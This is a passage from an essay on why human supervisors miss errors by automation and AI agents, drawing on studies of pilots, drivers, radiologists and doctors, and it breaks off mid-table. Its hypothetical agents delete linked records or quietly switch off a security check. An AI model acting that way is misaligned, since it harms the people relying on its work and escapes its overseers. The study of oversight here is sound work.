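where *L* is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the action were harmful than if it were sound, *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, and each *C* is the cost of that kind of mistake. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the first factor is 999. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, she should flag only when the evidence points to harm by about 10 to 1. At present she flags at 1.7 to 1. The table shows the results of changing her threshold while her sensitivity stays the same (*d′* = 2.9).

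| Policy | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | Sound actions flagged, out of 99,900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present one | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Best if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 75 | about 1,220 | 5.8% |
| Best if a miss costs 1,000 times as much | 93 | about 7,160 | 1.3% |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless halt, the supervisor is right to let 15 more harmful actions through, because this avoids almost 3,800 needless halts. If a miss is more than about 590 times as bad, she should flag more actions than she does now. Losing a customer database could easily be thousands of times as bad as a needless halt.

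In her daily work, she sees only the harm done by needless halts. The annoyance they cause is immediate, while a missed error may come to light weeks later in another department, or never. She may therefore settle into the cautious flagging shown in the second row when her job calls for the approach in the third.

### The gorilla in the scan

A supervisor can only weigh evidence she has noticed. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, across five slices of the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

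Expertise helped more with finding nodules, the assigned task, than with noticing the gorilla. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules, while 25 untrained people found 12%. Four radiologists and none of the untrained people saw the gorilla. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, comments that the radiologists who missed it were competent but human. They were looking for something small, round and white, and the gorilla was big, irregular and black.

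Radiologists are not trained to find gorillas, so the result might not apply to abnormalities they are trained to find. A follow-up reported by the University of Utah used a real abnormality, a breast tumour 9 centimetres across. Of 50 radiologists searching the scans for lung nodules, 66% missed it. In a second group of 30, who were looking for a broader range of abnormalities, 3% missed it. Years of experience did not predict who would miss the tumour.

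The instructions made far more difference than experience. A programmer told to check an agent's code for bugs may read every line competently and still not notice that the agent is running it on the live database.

### From the dial to the log

Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to real work. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* (2018) cites reports of a decrement in air traffic control, nuclear plants, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening, and the research itself began with a failure in a real job. Klein and Feltmate nevertheless find much of the research unrealistic. To measure *d′* reliably, experimenters choose tasks that produce many false alarms or ask for a confidence rating after every response, and real watchkeeping seldom involves either. The evidence behind established practice can also be thin. US airports, for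 example, have limited screeners to 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray, but researchers who examined the rule in 2015 could not tell where it had come from.

Broadbent reviewed the experiments in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay in view. Text in an agent's log stays on the screen until it scrolls away, so long hours may do less damage to someone reading a log than to someone watching Mackworth's dial. This advantage shrinks as the agent speeds up, because a line that leaves the screen after two seconds is nearly as fleeting as a double jump on the dial. Rarity is a problem even when signals stay in view, as they do in mammograms and X-rays.

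In other respects the supervisor's task is harder. Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a signal looked like, whereas an agent can go wrong in ways that nobody has described to the supervisor. She may also be answering email while she monitors the agent, but the participants had nothing else to do. Unlike Mackworth's clock, the agent is doing work for her, and because it usually gets that work right, she may check it less often than its error rate warrants, a habit known as automation complacency.

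## Simulator experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers

Researchers use simulators to test whether crews notice when an airliner's automation fails, because causing a failure in flight would be unsafe. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the experiment that most later work on complacency builds on. They gave 24 people, none of them professional pilots, simplified cockpit tasks on a computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch the faults that the system missed.

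For some people, the system missed the same share of faults throughout. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the two groups differed clearly. People with the steady system caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people whose system varied.

People detected faults very well with whichever system they had when watching the gauges was their only task, so the faults were easy enough to see. They missed faults when they also had to manage steering and fuel, because they shifted attention away from the gauges, which the system seemed to be handling. A database administrator who answers email while her agent runs divides her attention in the same way.

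Faults were also common in this experiment. Even at its most reliable, the system missed about two faults every ten minutes, so people had regular reminders that it was fallible, whereas people supervising an agent that goes wrong once a month would get hardly any.

### An aid that both helps and harms

Parasuraman and colleagues compared two kinds of automation, while Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, compared people working with and without an automated aid. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

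There were 100 events. The aid gave correct directions for 88, stayed silent on six and gave wrong directions for the other six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directions followed, of six | 3.9 | does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

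With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events it got wrong, so they did better overall. But the aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. In many jobs, automation fails on unusual events, where mistakes are serious.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. They still failed to respond to 41% of the events it didn't flag, compared with 3% for students working without it. Blind faith is therefore a poor explanation for these results, because people can believe that a machine makes mistakes and still wait for its alert before acting.

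### Professional pilots and controllers

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots rather than students, who have little at stake and no training in the work. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In some events, the automation failed with no alert, for example by not loading a new altitude. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures.

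In another event, the automation gave a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the trial, which simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing for the flights, the pilots were reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire.

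Ignoring a real engine fire could be disastrous, so the shutdowns are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they first appear. The pilots' memories are harder to explain as sensible caution. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A pilot who believes he has checked will not go back and check, and any incident report he writes will describe a check that never happened.

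Aviation Today suggests self-doubt as another explanation. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that the computer knows something he has missed. This would lead to the same shutdown as excessive trust, but the remedy would be to keep him better informed rather than to warn him about computers.

The false-fire trial had no group of pilots working without the automation. An earlier NASA simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), did include one. Professional crews faced confusing signs of engine trouble. Three-quarters of the crews with a checklist that sensed the aircraft's state and recommended a shutdown turned off the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of the crews using paper. There were only a few crews, but the difference is large. The crews with the automated checklist also discussed less information before they acted.

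Telling the 1998 pilots that they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had less mental work to do. When the researchers made it miss one particular conflict, fewer controllers detected that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

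Eye tracking indicated that controllers missed the conflict because the aid changed where they looked. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than they did when working unaided. They knew how to find conflicts, and found more of them when they had to search for themselves.

### Approving what the automation proposes

In all these experiments, people had to notice problems on their own. That should be easier when the automation needs their approval before it acts, an arrangement aviation researchers call management by consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested it with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Their study is the closest early match to a person approving an AI agent's actions.

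Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about route, height and speed. The clearances arrived by data link, which sends messages directly to the aircraft's systems instead of by voice over the radio. Every descent contained a different conflict between what the automation was about to do and what the pilot should have wanted. The pilot could refuse the automation's proposal or step in later if the aircraft began to do something wrong.

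*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into goal conflicts, where the instruction itself is bad, and implementation conflicts, where the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out badly. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | Equivalent for a database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks another rule or constraint | Delete invoices that the law requires the company to keep |
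| Impossible goal | The instruction doesn't fit the current situation, such as "descend" to a height above the aircraft | Restore a backup that doesn't exist |
| Implementation does too little | The automation leaves out part of the task | Update one copy of a customer's address and leave the other |
| Implementation does too much | The automation adds an action the operator did not expect | Delete old customer accounts and, with them, every linked order |
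| Implementation in an unwanted way | The automation reaches the goal by a bad route | Move the data through an unsecured server |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They were worse at detecting implementation conflicts than goal conflicts, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

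*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how a pilot can miss a change made by the automation when a controller moves an aircraft to a parallel runway. The pilot enters the new runway in the flight management computer, which stores the route and the height limits for the descent. On the 757, changing the runway also deletes those limits. The designers assumed that a new runway might mean landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But the limits still apply to a parallel runway, and the controller expects the pilot to follow them. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed and flies on without the limits.

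Experienced pilots check the automation by looking for the signs they expect. This is efficient, and it works well when the automation does too little, because an expected sign is missing. But when the automation does too much, all the expected signs are there, and the pilot has no reason to look for anything else. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug and sees that it's fixed may not notice that the agent also switched off a security check.

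Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. The computer could also display only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot had to realise that a fact mattered and remember which page held it before picking it out.

Time pressure made detection worse. Olson explains this with a review of decision-making research, which found that people in a hurry use less of the available information, give more weight to whatever they consider most important, and tend to settle on one strategy. A pilot answering a request probably cares most about whether the proposal matches the clearance. A hurried pilot would therefore overlook side effects, which were the conflicts pilots already found hardest to detect. The same could happen to a supervisor with a backlog of approval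 requests.

But extra time is only a partial remedy. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which people judged whether photographs matched, with advice from a simulated facial recognition system. When the system was wrong, its advice cut accuracy by 31% under low time pressure and by about 45% under medium and high pressure. This difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Most people failed to overturn the errors even when they had the most time.

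All of Olson and Sarter's pilots were qualified on the aircraft, but those with 600 to 1,500 hours on the type were the least likely to notice the automation behaving inappropriately. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough of the system's odd behaviour to make up for it. If that is right, detection does not improve steadily with experience, and a supervisor may be worse at catching an agent's errors after a year than she was in her first month. But the study divided 30 pilots by experience, so each group was small, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a training schedule on it.

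Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind this work, reports that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control and, unexpectedly, with low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. A speculative explanation for the second is that pilots who distrust a system may use it less and so know less about what it does. Whatever the reason, making supervisors more suspicious of an agent would not necessarily make them better at catching its errors.

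Olson also reports that second crew members catch relatively few errors, because they understand the situation and the automation the same way the first pilot does. By the waiting-time formulas, a second reviewer can considerably shorten a queue of approval requests, but would probably need different information from the first to catch more errors.

Later studies of how people approve automation's proposals have often used errors that are easier to catch. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies of how agents explain themselves. In six of them, participants had to respond to the automation's proposals, and in several of those six they chose between plans for unmanned vehicles or checked the plans against stated criteria such as speed, fuel or mission constraints. A supervisor with such criteria knows what to look for, but Olson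 and Sarter's pilots had no list that included checking whether the computer had deleted their height limits.

### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor needs to know what is going on before she can judge whether an action is wrong. Researchers call this situation awareness, which includes noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. Bainbridge had argued that operators who only watch would lose this awareness. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested the idea with a route-planning task.

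In one experiment, participants who were not professional navigators chose routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. Some decided alone, some watched the system decide, and others used a system that offered advice, asked for consent, or acted unless they vetoed the decision. The system then failed, and participants had to choose routes alone. Those who had been working with full automation took longer to decide. They knew the facts on the display about as well as the other participants did, but understood less of what those facts meant.

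Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. If they are right, watching the screen closely is not enough. An administrator could read and repeat every line of an agent's log without having judged whether the agent was doing the right thing.

Professional pilots also lose track of what their aircraft is doing. In one of Olson's scenarios, air traffic control cleared the aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its current one. Pilots whose aircraft loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice, because they were less aware of their altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them assumed the autopilot was faulty and started troubleshooting it, even though it was doing what they had approved.

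Stepping in can also be slow for reasons unrelated to awareness. Olson cites a survey of glass-cockpit pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand. A supervisor who can halt an agent with one button may still need several minutes to get it to resume the job correctly.

Automation can improve awareness too. Some research that Olson reviews found that pilots relieved of detailed control better understood the overall route and the hazards along it. Pilots also detected failures better in some autopilot studies, where the automation reduced their workload without removing information they needed. The effect of automation therefore depends partly on how supervisors use the time it saves and what information the display still shows them.

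Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects performance, workload and situation awareness. More automation clearly improved performance when the automation worked. It also reduced workload, though less consistently. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

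AI agents are well past that boundary because their purpose is to choose actions. But the analysis combined results according to whether they were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size. Many experiments in this field also use students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a more recent air traffic control simulation, used 204 undergraduates to compare two degrees of automation.

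The trade-off may be weaker among professionals in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no such trade-off among licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. These operators work in teams, have years of training and can draw on many sources of information, any of which could protect them when the automation fails. The result is a serious objection to assuming that every expert will lose awareness as a student does. It applies less well to a programmer who supervises several coding agents alone.

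It is also hard to persuade an organisation to use less automation, because the gains appear every day in ordinary operation, while the losses appear only when the automation fails. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with drones, found better mission performance and lower stress and workload when the drone asked for consent or acted unless vetoed than at the two lower levels of autonomy. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant complained about "just reviewing".

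### Drivers who look but do not act

The best measurements of how long it takes to resume control come from studies of drivers. Most drivers have years of driving practice but little experience supervising a car that drives itself. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to begin steering or braking. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

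A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 80 metres in the 2.7 seconds before the driver first responds, and that response may be wrong. Drivers in most of these studies also heard or felt a takeover alarm. Supervisors get no such alarm from an agent that is deleting the wrong records without detecting its error.

Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or doing something else that required their eyes. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. This is failure practice of the most basic kind, and it helped people whose general driving skill could hardly have changed in an hour. (It also means that studies with repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long the first one takes on a real road.)

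Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that making drivers keep watching the road is not a sufficient remedy. They had 106 drivers supervise cars with highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained to them what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They had expected the car to brake or steer. The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, by contrast, was looking away from the road.

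These drivers noticed the sign and could certainly recognise a stationary car. They failed at the next step of a catch, deciding that it was their job to act. After half an hour of good driving by the machine, it was reasonable to wait a moment to see what it would do, but they had only a moment in which to act. A supervisor who sees an agent connect to the live database might also wait, assuming that the agent has a reason or will correct itself. Her expertise would not necessarily shorten the wait, because if she has watched an agent recover from many false starts, she has good reason to expect it to recover from this one.

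Deciding when to take over is especially awkward for the driver of a car that brakes late. If she steps in early, she may interrupt a system that was about to respond correctly, but if she waits until it is clearly failing, she takes over at the most difficult point. A person supervising an AI agent faces the same choice, and has an added incentive to wait if she is measured on how much work gets done.

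### When checking less is sensible

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that automation complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions. Later research has found automation bias among medical specialists too.

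The finding that experts are susceptible leaves open whether they are less susceptible than novices. Measuring the difference would require giving professionals and beginners the same task with the same failures, which few of these experiments did. "Simple practice" also excludes regular periods of manual control and training that includes the system's failures, either of which might work better.

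Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, question whether the experiments show complacency at all. They write that calling an operator complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once. How often she should check each one depends on how often it goes wrong and how serious an error would be, and even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss errors that occur while she is looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than she should have.

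A simple model gives an idea of how often that is. Suppose that each check of an agent costs the supervisor *c* minutes, that the agent goes wrong λ times a minute on average, and that every minute an error runs undetected creates *k* minutes of repair work. If she checks every *T* minutes, an error runs for *T*/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

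which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / λ*k*)

Say that a check takes 30 seconds and each undetected minute creates ten minutes of repairs.

| The agent goes wrong once in | Best time between checks | Average repair work per error | Chance of finding an error within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 minutes | 39 minutes | 13% |
| 100 hours | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 4% |
| 1,000 hours | 77 minutes | 6.5 hours | 1% |

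As the agent becomes more reliable, the best supervisor checks it less often, so each error has done more damage by the time she finds it. Total damage still falls because errors are so much rarer. With an agent that goes wrong once in 100 hours, a supervisor who checked every three hours would be complacent, but one who checked every 24 minutes would not be, even if she missed an error that did its damage in one minute. An investigator could not tell from the damage alone whether the supervisor had been complacent.

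The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it does not apply to an agent that can destroy something irreplaceable within seconds.

Moray and Inagaki's criticism applies well to the 1993 experiment, which counted the faults people caught and not how often they looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made some progress on the question by calculating the best checking strategy for a similar flight simulation. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Departing from it hurt performance more among people whose automation was steadily and highly reliable, which is some evidence of complacency. But their checking became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it worse.

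Metzger and Parasuraman's eye tracking is stronger evidence because it measured where controllers looked as well as what they caught. Still, looking at the radar less when an aid also monitors it may be a sensible use of attention. Whether those controllers looked too little depends on how often the aid fails in service and how serious a missed conflict would be. The risk of a collision between two aircraft would justify watching the radar closely.

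## Experiments on trust: specialists given wrong machine advice

How often a supervisor should check an agent depends on how often it goes wrong, but she rarely has a measured error rate, so she goes by how much she trusts it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what the person actually does. An administrator may distrust an agent and still let it run because she has no time to do the work herself.

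### Right on average, wrong on the case

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. They add that trust should be specific, differing from one function to another and changing when the situation makes the system more or less capable.

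Trust calibration therefore means matching reliance both to the system's average reliability and to its reliability on the case at hand. A supervisor whose reliance is right on average can still fail completely to adjust it to individual cases.

Suppose an agent sends 100 approval requests. 95 are sound, but in the other five the agent has confused two databases with similar names. Two supervisors, Ana and Beth, correctly believe that the agent is right 95% of the time, and each refuses five requests. Ana refuses the five longest commands because long commands look risky to her.

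| Kind of request | Requests | Harmful | Refused by Ana | Refused by Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database name unlike any other | 90 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Two databases with similar names | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Beth rely on the agent equally, but Ana misses every error and Beth catches them all. Ana would have made fewer mistakes by approving everything. A questionnaire about the agent's reliability would not reveal the difference between them. Beth needs to know about databases to pick out the five harmful requests, but knowing only that similar names are the danger would cut the requests she has to check carefully from 100 to ten.

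### What a clean record proves

Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, by hand or with automatic controllers, to study how trust changes with experience. Operators' trust depended on how well the plant was running, whether a fault had occurred, and how much they had trusted it before, so trust took time to recover after a fault. Whether they chose manual or automatic control also depended on how confident they were in their own ability to run the plant.

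Lee and Moray identified three bases for trust: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. After months with an agent, a supervisor knows most about its performance. That is good evidence about common errors but poor evidence about rare ones. If each action independently has a probability *p* of doing harm, the chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when

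*p* ≈ 3/*n*

so after 1,000 actions without harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 333. To be similarly confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 harmless actions.

A long run of successes is only weak evidence that an agent is very safe rather than fairly safe. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions has a 61% chance of completing 500 without harm, and an agent ten times safer has a 95% chance. After 500 successes, the evidence favours the safer agent by only about 1.6 to 1, although by then the supervisor may feel that she knows the agent well.

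Her record of the agent's errors is also likely to make it look safer than it is, because she counts every error she misses as a success. If an agent does harm once in 1,000 actions and she catches a third of those errors, it will seem to do harm once in 3,000. And a year of good work on one database is little help in predicting what the agent will do when somebody adds another with a similar name. Someone who understands how the agent chooses a database might predict that it will confuse the two, but years of database work do not teach that.

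### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

Researchers usually study how specialists respond to wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale that helps doctors decide a patient's next step. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

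| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's announcement *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the advice was right, this group was less than three percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced group. When it was wrong, the very experienced group was 26 points more accurate but still got more than half the mammograms wrong. A hospital that tested its readers only while the system was working well would see almost no benefit from experience, and might conclude that it didn't need its senior staff.

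Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. The gap between the two columns reflects help from right advice as well as harm from wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that no patients were affected, and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The 45.5% is also a rough figure because it comes from only five very experienced readers.

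Some experts resist wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 23% of those scans unremarkable, down from 63% without the marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

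An AI's false mark gives an expert something to check, but a finding the AI misses does not. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, but the result resembles what happened to the air traffic controllers whose aid missed a conflict.

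### Doctors trained to question the model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

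Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to use the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

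This training was not enough to protect the doctors in the trial. It may still have helped, but the trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group. The published results also do not separate junior from senior doctors, so the trial cannot show how much medical experience helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 doctors but gave flawed recommendations to both groups to test a confidence display, so it cannot confirm the size of the harm.

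### Newer experiments on the single case

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring whether doctors can tell good advice from bad in individual cases. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

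In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The doctors did look at the evidence, but it misled them, since a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

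These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. The result is still worrying for anyone who plans to have agents justify their requests, because a plausible justification could make an expert less likely to refuse a bad request.

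Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. With numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That would be sensible if the AI were as accurate as she is and made its errors independently.

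On average, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct assessment about 7% of the time. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more common. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

A large trial of lung pathology gives a much lower figure. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. The two results may be compatible, because the frequency of harm depends on three things:

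share of cases harmed = P(advice is wrong) × P(expert would have been right alone) × P(expert gives way)

The last two probabilities apply to cases where the advice is wrong. Suppose an expert would be right alone in 80% of those cases but follows the wrong advice in a third of that 80%. If the advice is wrong 30% of the time, it leads her into error in 8% of all her cases. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the figure is about 0.5%, although she is equally susceptible in both situations. A low rate of these errors may therefore mean only that the AI is rarely wrong, and the rate will rise if the AI starts making more mistakes.

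Experts can also see the right answer and still act on the wrong one, like the drivers who hit an object they were looking at. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, on breast images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, 19.4% of those who had categorised the image correctly changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

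### Experts who ignore good advice

If experts follow wrong advice less often, they may be following all advice less often. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Lee and Moray's work suggests why. People who are confident in their own ability have less reason to hand over to a machine, and experts are more confident whether or not the machine outperforms them. Medical Economics describes a review in which distrust of algorithms was strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 barely changed doctors' diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first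 impressions, but the trial did not test this.

In the dermatology experiment, doctors who were wrong at first failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 61 of 171 decisions (36%). When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). Making these doctors more sceptical of the model would probably have led them to abandon fewer right answers but also to reject more correct advice.

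As with a supervisor's reluctance to flag, only a better ability to tell right from wrong reduces both mistakes, which here are following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. The mammography experiment offers some evidence that very experienced radiologists have this ability, because they did much better than their less experienced colleagues with wrong advice and no worse with right advice. The forecasters, by contrast, were less accurate because they relied less on the advice.

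The kind of expertise may matter too. Lee and See cite research by Riley (1996) in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Experience with a tool may therefore increase reliance on it, while confidence in one's own judgement reduces it. A senior programmer who has used an agent for a year has a lot of both experience with the tool and confidence in their own judgement.

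### Endoscopists when the AI is off

Regular use of a machine might also make experts worse at working without it, as Bainbridge feared. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths live on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences (odds ratio 0.69).

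The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and differences in the patients. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss is permanent. The endoscopists did colonoscopies throughout, so if the decline is real, they may have searched less actively rather than lost the skill.

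A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI, across 5,013 procedures. They counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
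|---|---|---|---|
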